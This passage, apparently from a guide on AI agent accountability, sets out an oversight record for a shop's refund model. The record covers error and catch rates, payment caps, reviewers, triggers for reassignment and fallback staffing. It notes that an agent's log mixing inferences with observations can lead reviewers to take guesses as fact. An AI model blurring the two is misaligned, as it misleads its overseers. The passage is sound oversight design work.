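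| Responsible agent | Refund model, with its exact version, supplier and instructions |
| Evidence | 80 errors in 2,000 past claims; reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors |
| Limits | The payment program pays only reviewed claims, up to £32,000 a day for small refunds and £1,000 a day without a scan, unless a clerk has decided the claim |
| Supervisor | Six reviewers, who must check each claim within 24 hours |
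| Reasons to reassign | A new version of the model; an error rate above 5%; a catch rate below 50%; the no-scan cap reached two days in a row |

The evidence entry should also state what the agent must save for each claim. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* gives as examples preserving source records and distinguishing observations from inferences. For a refund, "the warehouse scanned the parcel at 14:03" is an observation, and "the item was probably faulty on arrival" is an inference. If the log mixes the two, a reviewer may mistake the agent's guess for a fact. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends testing whether people can reconstruct who was responsible after an incident. The shop could give a staff member the record of one wrong refund and ask who made the decision, who checked it and who had accepted the risk.

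The reasons to reassign come from the calculations. If the reviewers caught less than 50% of the agent's errors, the clerks would make fewer errors than the agent and its reviewers. If the agent's error rate rose above 5%, it would make over 100 errors a day and the comparison would need new figures. A new version of the model counts as a new assignment.

Each reason also needs a realistic alternative. If the shop had to withdraw the agent tomorrow, it would need 20 clerks but would have only six reviewers, plus whoever handles the exceptions. Six people can decide 630 claims a day if they still know how to do the work, so 1,370 of the first day's claims would be left over and many would miss the 48-hour deadline. The record should name a replacement, either an earlier version of the model or a group of trained temporary staff, and specify which claims to decide first. Starting with the 400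 large ones would cover about two-thirds of the money.
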